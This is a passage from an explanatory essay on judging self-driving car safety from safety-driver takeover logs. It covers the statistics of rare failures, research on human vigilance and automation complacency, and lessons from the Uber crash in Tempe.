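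A finite run of later successes can restore the assessor's confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, but if it also records the type, confidence may drop to zero and never recover. For example, a sceptic may accept that even a good monitor fails occasionally, but suspect that all of a good monitor's failures are missed hazards. A single false alarm then proves to the sceptic that the monitor is not good, and no number of later successes can change that. The sceptic could not draw this conclusion from a log that omits the type of failure. An assessor using CBI has to allow for this view unless they have evidence against it.

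If the assessor does have evidence that each type of mistake occurs at least once in 10<sup>15</sup> decisions, even in the best monitors, recovery is possible but slow. After about 900 billion faultless decisions and one failure of known type, the monitor needs about ten trillion more faultless decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as with the less detailed log. One car making ten decisions a second would take more than 30,000 years to make that many.

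Salako and Muhammad chose these targets for illustration rather than deriving them from the risk of a crash. They also assume that every label is correct and, in the main analysis, that decisions are independent, which is at best approximately true of a car deciding several times a second. Their numbers therefore can't be applied to safety drivers, but their reasoning can, because it depends only on there being two kinds of mistake. If a log doesn't record the type of each failure, they suggest that the assessor work out the result for every possible combination and use the worst. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each.

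Such a record is harder to compile for a safety driver, because nothing is logged when the driver doesn't intervene. Someone has to review recordings of uneventful driving to find the hazards the driver missed. Otherwise the log will contain catches and false interventions, but hardly any misses.

### A trial in which the supervised driver was human

Takeovers can be informative when they are classified properly, as a study of remote driving shows. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed the training of 25 remote drivers at Vay, where Hans works. Vay's staff steer cars from a control station using live video. The safety driver in each car was supervising a remote driver rather than a machine learning system, so the results are not direct evidence about automated driving.

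The remote drivers covered 14,292 km in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Hans and Adamy kept only the interventions in which the safety driver was right to take over because the remote driver had made an error, excluding technical failures and mistakes by other road users. They used video to sort the remaining 183 interventions by cause, such as braking too late for a sign or drifting out of the lane. Interventions per 100 km fell steeply over each remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off.

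This is more convincing than a falling disengagement rate in California, because someone had checked that each takeover was appropriate. Unusually, the remote drivers also announced what they intended to do, so a safety driver could take over as soon as the car departed from the plan. An automated car would have to display its plans to allow the same check.

Part of the improvement may still reflect which drivers remained in the data, since all 25 contributed to the first 200 km of experience but only 16 to the stretch between 500 and 800 km. The safety drivers might also have grown more relaxed with experienced colleagues and let more errors pass. The list of appropriate takeovers can't show whether this happened, because it leaves out both the errors they missed and their unnecessary takeovers.

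### The minimum record

An intervention can be used as evidence when someone who was not in the car can work out what it prevented. The table lists the minimum information a developer would have to keep to make this possible.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every takeover, including those that seem unnecessary, and whether the driver, the car or a planned test started it | The company's own view of what counts determines the rate |
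| Distance driven, software version, type of road and conditions | A change of route or software looks like a change in safety |
| The driver's reason, noted at the first safe opportunity | Discomfort and distrust are hard to tell from danger |
| The car's movements and sensor data from before and after the takeover | Nobody can replay the event |
| A verdict under a rule fixed in advance, by someone other than the driver, with the assumptions behind any replay | Nobody can check or repeat the judgement |
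| What actually happened, and the expected severity had the driver not intervened | A scraped bumper counts the same as a serious injury |
| Missed hazards found in recordings of uneventful driving, counted separately from false interventions | The catch probability remains unknown |

Suppose a safety driver brakes because a cyclist seems too close. The developer replays the event without the braking, using a range of plausible reactions by the cyclist. In six out of ten equally likely cases, the car hits the cyclist, usually causing a minor injury. The assessor can then record 0.6 of a catch instead of choosing between zero and one. If the sensor data are missing, the takeover still belongs in the log as an event of unknown type.

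## When do incidents become too rare to be informative?

Even a carefully kept record of takeovers is useful only if it includes some hazardous failures. A car that fails every 10,000 miles produces plenty, but the developer of one that fails far less often may test for months and have nothing to classify. The number of miles needed depends on what the developer wants to conclude. We first assume that the log is complete, meaning that every hazardous failure appears in it as either a catch or an incident.

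### How many clean miles a claim needs

The rule of three follows from a short calculation. Suppose a car has a hazardous failure with probability λ in any one mile. It completes that mile safely with probability 1 − λ and, if the miles are independent of each other, it completes N miles safely with probability (1 − λ)<sup>N</sup>. For small λ this is almost exactly exp(−λN). The assessor then looks for the failure rate that would make a clean record a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

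exp(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/N.

A car with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of having no failures. By the same formula, a car must drive 3/λ miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below λ. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

The table applies this to four rates. The last column uses an imaginary fleet from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The fleet's 100 cars drive day and night at an average of 25 mph.

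| Failure rate to rule out | Clean miles for 95% confidence | Time for the 100-car fleet |
|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 12 hours |
| one in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 5 days |
| one in a million miles | 3 million | 50 days |
| one in 100 million miles | 300 million | 14 years |

The same arithmetic applies to any test made up of separate trials. A standard test of handwriting recognition has 10,000 images of digits, so a perfect score would only support the claim that a program's error rate is below 3 in 10,000. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a handful of the images are ambiguous, which puts the practical limit nearer to one error in a thousand. By comparison, human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles.

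Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, stress that 95% confidence is very different from a 95% probability that the car is safe. To give a probability that the car is safe, an assessor also needs a view of how likely that was before the test began.

### Why precision depends on the number of failures

An upper bound only rules out high failure rates. To estimate the rate itself, a developer needs to see some failures. If λN failures are expected over N miles, the standard error as a share of the estimate is 1/√(λN), so precision depends only on the expected number of failures. Halving this relative error takes four times as many miles, and a car that is ten times as safe has to drive ten times as far to reach the same relative error.

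The supervised car that fails once every 10,000 miles had about 100 failures in a million miles. The next table shows how the results of the same million-mile programme change as the car improves.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in a million miles | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 miles | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| one in 100,000 miles | 10 | 32% | 1 in 22,000 |
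| one in a million miles | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| one in 10 million miles | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |

The last car is a thousand times safer than the first, but its developer knows far less about its failure rate. Nine times out of ten, the programme will record no failures, and dividing failures by miles will give a rate of zero, which is too low. Otherwise it will record at least one, and the estimate will be at least ten times too high, so no possible result gives an accurate estimate. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the true rate, the developer would have to drive a billion miles.

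The safety driver also contributes much less to the measurement. The driver who made about 98 catches in the original example would make only about one every 10 million miles with the improved car, even if just as attentive. The developer still pays for the supervision and still gets the protection, but gets hardly any data from it.

After a million miles without an incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound that is 30 times the improved car's true rate, and it would be a mistake to treat that bound as an estimate. Drug regulators ask companies to use the same rule when a side effect did not appear in any trial, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, warns that the result can make the side effect look more common than it is.

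### Telling a safe car from a dangerous one

A developer may not need to know the rate precisely, since it might be enough to tell a safe car from one that is clearly too dangerous. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini asks whether a car that has driven a million miles without a death kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate, or one per 10 million.

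A car with the lower rate has a 99.0% chance of driving a million miles without a death (exp(−0.01)), and a car with the higher rate has a 90.5% chance (exp(−0.1)). A clean record is therefore only 1.09 times as likely for the safer car. An assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be 52% sure that the car has the lower rate.

Over N miles, this factor is exp((10<sup>−7</sup> − 10<sup>−8</sup>)N). It reaches 20 at about 33 million miles, which would raise the same assessor's confidence from 50% to 95%. The distance depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. If the dangerous car killed one person per 50 million miles instead of one per 10 million, a factor of 20 would take 300 million miles without a death.

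A death would be much stronger evidence than a clean record. One death during the million miles is about nine times as likely with the more dangerous car. But even that car has less than a one in ten chance of killing anyone over this distance, and the safety driver is there to prevent such a death.

### A safe car can fail the test

Suppose a regulator sets a target failure rate, λ<sub>target</sub>, and approves any car that drives 3/λ<sub>target</sub> miles without a failure. This protects the public well, since a car that fails twice as often as the target has only a 1 in 400 chance of approval. But it also rejects many cars that deserve approval.

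| True failure rate | Expected failures during the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| twice the target | 6 | 0.25% |
| equal to the target | 3 | 5% |
| half the target | 1.5 | 22% |
| a tenth of the target | 0.3 | 74% |
| a sixtieth of the target | 0.05 | 95% |

A car that is twice as safe as the regulator requires fails this test more than three times out of four. A car must be nearly 60 times as safe as required to have a 95% chance of passing. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a car is unsafe.

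The regulator could allow a few failures, but the test would then have to be longer to protect the public equally well. With up to five failures allowed, the car has to drive about three and a half times as far. A car that is twice as safe as required then passes more often, but still only 57% of the time. A test cannot be short, hard for dangerous cars to pass, and easy for good cars to pass unless the good cars are much safer than the target.

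### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died in traffic crashes in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. Their hypothetical fleet would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had 55 vehicles at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

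The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, and to show that they are safer than human drivers if they really are 20% safer. They did the same calculations for reported injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
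|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Lower rate than human drivers, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row requires about 96 events in each column, almost the same as in the original million-mile example. At the distances in the last row, cars that are really 20% safer have an 80% chance of proving it. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, the chance would be only 50%. If the cars were only 5% safer, the 11 billion miles would rise to 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years of driving. A regulator who only wanted to know that the cars were not much worse than people would need fewer miles.

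These numbers rest on several assumptions, including that the human rate is known exactly. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicles, and Kalra and Paddock accept that properly allowing for this uncertainty would increase the distances. Many minor crashes also go unreported, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would put the true figure at 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported one.

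They also assume that miles are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Zhao and colleagues defend this as a first approximation, since simple, unchanged safety subsystems might keep the overall rate steady while engineers change the parts that rely on machine learning. But miles on the same streets are not independent. Uber's test cars covered roughly 550,000 miles on a single loop in Tempe. Even if they hit no pedestrian in that distance before the fatal crash, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about one in 180,000 miles, and only for pedestrians on that loop.

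The most doubtful assumption is that the car stays the same. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) compared the 20 million miles that Waymo then claimed with the required 275 million, and added that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence collected so far. Taken strictly, this would prevent most developers from ever accumulating much evidence. If the fleet of 100 cars received new software every three months, each version would drive about 5.5 million miles, enough to rule out failure rates above one in 1.8 million miles, and the next version would start again from zero. Strigini finds it absurd to ignore all experience with earlier versions, and few engineers would disagree, but how much of that experience should count depends on how sure the developer is that the update improved the car.

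Zhao and colleagues point out that most companies will see no fatal failures during testing if their cars are anywhere near the target. A company that does see one has to redesign the car, and the record that includes the death may not apply to the new version.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers had reached these conclusions long before anyone tested self-driving cars in large numbers. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discussed the requirement that a civil airliner have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the number is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable that regulators exempted software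 faults from the requirement, and asked whether anyone could show that software met it.

The calculation starts with an assessor who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate λ is proportional to exp(−λt<sub>0</sub>), so high rates are now much less plausible than low ones. For a given rate, the chance of t more hours without a failure is exp(−λt). The assessor averages this chance over all rates, weighting each by its plausibility, and gets an overall probability of t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t).

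If a system has run for time t<sub>0</sub> without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is one half when t equals t<sub>0</sub>. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The assessor can be 95% sure that the system will keep running without failure for only one nineteenth of the time it has already run.

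Littlewood and Strigini admit that the starting point is artificial, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they also considered an assessor who has tested a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must already have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours added about four percentage points.

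Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

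Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that should fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure would be weak evidence of the failure rate. To distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, Butler and Finelli designed a test that would wrongly reject the good system 5% of the time and wrongly accept the bad one 1% of the time. The test ends at the third failure, which would take 10,000 copies of the good system 342 years on average. The testers could stop earlier and accept the system once the copies had run long enough without a third failure, but even this would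 take about 93 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle very few inputs, because the length of testing depends on the number of inputs. If a program receives ten inputs a second, testing it in real time to their standard takes over a million years. If it receives one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, meeting the same standard takes about 16 months. They did not think this would help with flight controls, but it could matter for software that makes occasional decisions. This testing also requires a person or another program to judge whether each of several hundred million answers is right.

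Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts had shifted from the length of the test to whether the checking program could be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim was credible. They said they had only shown how much evidence a given claim needs, and had left readers to judge whether collecting it was feasible.

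### An empty log and a blind monitor

A human monitor is also a kind of checking program, and an imperfect one. Suppose that only a share v of the failures a safety driver misses ever comes to anyone's attention. Over N miles, the developer then expects cλN catches and (1−c)vλN visible misses in the log, or λN[c + (1−c)v] events instead of λN. Setting the chance of seeing none at 5%, as before, gives a new bound:

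λ ≤ 3 / (N[c + (1−c)v]).

The expression in square brackets is the share of hazardous failures that leave a trace. When it is close to one, the bound is 3/N, but when it is close to zero, even a very dangerous car can have an empty log. The table shows what could go undetected in a million miles without a catch or a visible incident.

| Catch probability (c) | Share of misses that become visible (v) | Share of failures that leave a trace | Highest failure rate compatible with an empty log | Silent failures expected at that rate |
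|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | one in 330,000 miles | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | one in 183,000 miles | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.145 | one in 48,000 miles | 18 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | one in 3,300 miles | about 300 |

When a safety driver is good at catching the car's mistakes, a record with no incidents is weaker evidence that the car is safe, because the driver may have prevented them. But if the log also includes the driver's interventions and is still empty, a good driver makes it stronger evidence, because they would probably have caught any mistakes the car made.

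The cars in the first and third rows would produce identical logs. To tell them apart, an assessor needs separate evidence about the drivers, and past evidence may not be enough, because catch probability can fall as failures become rare. If the assessor knows nothing about the drivers, the safe assumption is that c is zero, which gives a bound of 3/(Nv). If v is also unknown, no bound can be derived from the log.

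Medical researchers have a similar rule for drug trials that report no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The number of patients and the length of the study correspond to N, and the thoroughness of the search corresponds to the square brackets. If the doctors in a trial of 3,000 patients never asked about headaches, the trial provides no evidence about whether the drug causes them.

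The value of v also depends on the kind of harm. Someone nearly always notices a death on the road, so v is close to one and the catch probability drops out of the formula. Silent failures therefore make little difference to the 275 million miles, but they matter for lesser harm, like the imaginary cyclist's broken wrist. Minor events are frequent enough to count when deaths are too rare, but observers are also more likely to miss them.

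### What a clean record is still worth

A clean record can be strong evidence that a car is not terrible, even though it is weak evidence that the car is extremely safe. If a car had a hazardous failure every 100,000 miles on average and its log recorded every failure, it would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing a million miles without one. An assessor who sees such a record can safely dismiss that failure rate, but the same record barely helps distinguish a rate of one death per 100 million miles from one per 10 million.

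Weak evidence also accumulates. Each clean million miles multiplies the odds in favour of the safer of Strigini's two cars by 1.09, and 33 of them multiply the odds by 20, so even a single clean million miles is some evidence.

Zero events can even be convincing evidence when there was good reason to expect several. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, a paper on medical statistics, makes this point about trials in which nobody in the treated group has a complication but a moderate number of people in the comparison group do. For self-driving cars, the comparison group is human drivers, who have an estimated 382 crashes per 100 million miles, including unreported ones. At that rate, a human driver would have about 3.8 crashes in a million miles and only a 2% chance of having none. If a self-driving car has none over the same distance on similar roads, and the company has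 recorded every scrape, the car probably crashes less often than people do, but this record is almost no evidence about whether it kills people less often.

### Too few events for what?

Whether incidents are too rare to be informative depends on what the data is for. Developers who have far too little data to estimate an incident rate may still have enough to reject a bad system. For a car that causes one death per 100 million miles, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 deaths, or 10 billion miles. Distinguishing the car from one that is ten times as dangerous would take about 33 million miles without a death.

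Evidence can also be too weak to change a decision, depending on how close the decision-maker already is to changing it. Suppose a developer will withdraw the safety driver only when at least 95% sure that the car is the safer of Strigini's two. If the developer is now 50% sure, another clean million miles will raise this to 52%, and a death would lower it to about 10%. The driver stays in either case, so the million miles cannot change this decision. If the developer is already 94.8% sure, the same clean million miles raises this to 95.2%, and the driver leaves. Nearly all of that confidence came from something other than the last million miles, and an assessor should examine that source most closely.

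Deciding whether to continue testing with a driver aboard takes much less evidence, because the developer only has to show that the car and driver together are acceptably safe. If ordinary drivers cause a comparable incident every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one is enough to show with 95% confidence that the car and driver together cause them no more often, provided that such incidents do not go unnoticed. Showing with the same confidence that the car alone would kill no more than one person per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles, which is 200 times as far.

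## Do people still catch failures that almost never happen?

The strength of an empty log as evidence of safety depends on the probability, c, that the safety driver would have caught a failure. The calculations so far have treated c as fixed. But a driver who takes over every few minutes has a different job from one whose car almost never fails. Suppose a car averages 25 mph and has one hazardous failure every 100,000 miles. A driver who spends 2,000 hours a year in it will meet a failure about once every two years and will have seconds to respond.

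The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the general reason for concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can of a job and leave the rest to a person. That person has to watch the machine, which is exhausting, and take over when it can't handle the task, which may be when the work is hardest. The person also gets no practice, since the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than they did before automation.

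Several things could make a person worse at catching rare failures. Attention fades over a long watch, people come to rely on a system that is usually right, they overlook things they seldom see, and they lose skills and awareness when they are not in control. Psychologists have studied all four effects, but mostly with failures far more frequent than those of a good self-driving car.

### Attention fades within half an hour

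In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch. He built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps and occasionally made a double step. Military personnel watched it for two hours and reported the double steps they noticed. After half an hour their accuracy had fallen by about 10%, and it kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the session. They did better with shorter sessions, with breaks, and when someone told them how well they were doing.

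A 10% fall in the chance of catching a failure matters a great deal when a monitor starts out very good. If a safety driver's chance fell from 0.98 to 0.88, the share of failures missed would rise from 2% to 12%, and the same car would cause six times as many incidents late in the watch as at the start.

The decline also occurs in driving simulators. In one experiment, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated, partly automated car, watching for hazards the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which supports Bainbridge's view that watching a machine is tiring even when nothing happens.

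### Relying on a machine that is usually right

A person who is wide awake may still stop checking a machine that seems to be working well. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. They had 40 people do a simulated flying task in four half-hour sessions.

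*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design in more detail. Twenty-four adults each kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice each of the others and press a key. The researchers warned all participants that the computer was not completely reliable.

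For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels. Participants in the alternating group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Late in the last session, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

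Among the people whose computer stayed equally reliable throughout the experiment, those with the more reliable version did no worse than those with the less reliable one, although the NTSB concludes from other research that people monitor worse as machines get better. Monitoring suffered because the computer's reliability was constant, not because it rarely failed. Both versions failed far more often than a self-driving car would, leaving the person two or seven faults to catch every ten minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens when failures are years apart. But a mature car does have the feature that caused the trouble, since it behaves well in much the same way every day.

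The other tasks mattered as well. In Parasuraman and colleagues' study, people who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Complacency may therefore be partly a sensible way of dividing attention, since someone with three jobs and help with one of them will spend less time on that one. In a simulation of air traffic control, some people had a computer that looked for possible conflicts between aircraft. Researchers expected them to miss more of the conflicts the computer failed to detect than people working without it, but did not find this.

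### Overlooking what is rarely there

A person may look straight at a hazard and still fail to report it because hazards are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

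Wolfe and colleagues later found that people could still tell images with a target from images without one about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before saying yes. This is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad, because most suspicions are wrong when targets are rare. It is dangerous when a miss can kill someone and a false alarm causes only brief braking.

People in this experiment still missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare. In 10,000 images, they would miss about 350 of the 5,000 tools in the frequent condition and about 30 of the 100 in the rare one. Tools became 50 times rarer, but the share that people missed rose only about fourfold. On these figures, rarity makes monitors worse but does not cancel the benefit of having fewer failures. Nobody knows whether this holds for a driver who meets one failure every two years, and in a car the other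 mechanisms also operate.

### Losing skill and losing track

Even a monitor who notices the failure may no longer know what to do about it. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes a separate experiment on this question. Twenty-four young adults did the same three tasks by hand for ten minutes. For 18 of them, a computer then took over one of the tasks for ten minutes before they did it by hand again, and the cycle ran four times. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance when people took the task back. The ten-minute automated periods were evidently too short for people to lose their skill with the joystick.

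People may lose skills within months of starting to rely on a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined doctors in Poland who had begun to use software that highlights suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that concerns about skill loss apply to modern machine learning systems as well as to cockpits and control rooms.

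Losing track of the situation takes much less time than losing a skill. When a China Airlines flight lost power in one engine, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which kept the aircraft level enough to hide the problem from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled to the right and dropped steeply. The crew had to work out what was wrong while falling. A safety driver who looks up at the last moment is in a similar position.

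### What Uber had not checked

The driver in the fatal Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, a total of about 800 miles. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether a driver is watching the road.

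Video from the company's own camera showed NTSB investigators that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the three minutes or so before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. If a hazard that needed an immediate response had appeared at a random moment of that trip, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking away, so her catch probability for such hazards was probably well below 0.98.

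About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert as the automated system disengaged. The operator took control three seconds later, noted the event on the tablet, and switched the automation back on after another ten seconds. She could therefore respond promptly to an alert, but in the fatal failure the only one came 0.2 seconds before impact. Someone who has learned to expect alerts may be poorly prepared for a failure when none comes in time.

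Uber had foreseen this kind of hazard. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's closed-course training used motorised dummies to simulate them. The software could not reliably predict where such pedestrians would go, so their safety depended on the driver. But Uber had not established that drivers would still be attentive on their 73rd lap. It had no company-wide safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It checked driver videos only occasionally, usually after a report of a possible violation.

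Those few checks should have worried Uber, because between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The driver in Tempe was therefore not the only one to break the rule, though the checks can't show how common phone use was because they mostly followed complaints.

The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a television show was also misconduct, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed. The difference matters less to an assessor than to a court, because a catch probability has to cover the drivers a company actually employs, including those who break the rules.

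### A better car with the same number of incidents

A fall in the driver's catch probability, c, can cancel the benefit of a safer car. The car in the earlier examples had 100 hazardous failures in a million miles, and its driver caught 98% of them. The table shows what happens if engineers reduce the failures to ten and c either stays the same or falls. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured such a change on the road.

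| Failures per million miles | Catch probability (c) | Catches | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 98 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |

If the catch probability drops to 0.80, the public is no safer than before, even though the car fails a tenth as often. If it drops to 0.50, the improved car causes more incidents than the old one. In general, the incident rate λ(1−c) stays the same when the share of missed failures rises by the same factor as the failure rate falls.

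This can happen only if the driver was very good to begin with. A driver who caught nine failures in ten missed 10%, and that share can rise at most tenfold. If the car then failed a tenth as often, incidents would stay at their old level even if the driver caught nothing. The miss rate can grow by the largest factor for the best drivers, so a developer who depends on a catch probability of 0.99 or more should worry most about its decline.

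The developer may not be able to see the problem in the log either. The log would show about ten catches in the second row of the table and about eight in the third, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The expected number of incidents differs by a factor of ten, from 0.2 to two, but in both cases a million miles could easily pass without an incident.

### Why each pairing needs its own measurement

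A catch probability can fall even if the driver's attention and skill never change. Suppose 90 of the original car's 100 failures are obvious, such as stopping in the middle of a junction, and the driver catches all of them. The other ten are subtle, such as failing to predict that a pedestrian will step out, and the driver catches eight, for a total of 98 out of 100. Engineers find the obvious failures first and fix all 90. The driver still catches eight of the remaining ten, so the catch probability drops from 0.98 to 0.80.

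This gives the same result as the third row of the table, without any boredom, complacency or loss of skill. The repairs removed only failures that the driver was already catching, so the public is no safer. Development could plausibly go this way, since engineers usually notice frequent and conspicuous faults first. No programme to keep drivers alert would prevent this kind of decline.

Zhao and colleagues point out that as a car's machine learning software evolves, the failures its automatic safety subsystem has to handle change too. The same is true of safety drivers. A driver's catch probability describes how one person copes with the failures of one version of the software on one kind of road, so a developer can't apply it to another version without checking.

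Whether a person catches a failure often depends on how much time it leaves them to respond. A driver might need three seconds to look up, understand the situation and act. If one car fails by drifting slowly towards the edge of a wide lane, leaving five seconds, the driver would catch nearly every failure. If another fails by accelerating towards a stationary queue, leaving two seconds, the driver would catch hardly any. A test of alertness would give the driver the same score in both cars.

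The system's design also affects how much time the operator has left to react. A warning at the start of the one-second braking delay in Uber's software would probably have come too late in Tempe, but in a slower emergency it could have helped the operator catch a failure they would otherwise have missed. Changing the alerts, displays or braking rules therefore also changes c.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

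After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. Mackworth's results support shorter watches, but he found most of the decline in the first half hour, so a two-hour stretch is still long. The limit would also have made no difference in Tempe, because the driver had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

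Uber also fitted a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Such a system would very likely have exposed the Tempe driver's behaviour well before the crash. But the camera only shows where the driver is looking. A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else will not set off the chime, and the experiment on rare targets shows that people can miss things even while actively searching for them.

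The company also brought back a second employee in the passenger seat. If two people each miss 20% of failures, and do so independently, both will miss only 4%. But two bored people on the same quiet road may well stop paying attention at the same time, and each may assume that the other is watching. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reports that people in teams also make errors because they rely too much on automated aids. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated device had failed to detect.

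A stronger argument for the second person is that they can take over the note-taking. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who only had to monitor did it very well, at least over half-hour sessions. Under Uber's new arrangement, the driver only had to watch the road and intervene, while the passenger operated the tablet. This change has the most direct experimental support of all the changes, although the experiment used gauges on a screen and frequent faults.

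Training is only a partial remedy. According to the same review, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not fix this. Neither training nor instructions prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. Training does teach people how to respond, which addresses Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. The driver in Tempe had completed at least three weeks of training and knew how to respond, but she did not have enough time in the final seconds.

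A developer can also add an automatic backup, which doesn't become less attentive when failures are rare. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo makes the system and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left the braking on. Such a system catches some of the failures that a distracted driver would miss, but it also changes which failures are left for the driver, so the probability that the driver catches them needs to be measured again.

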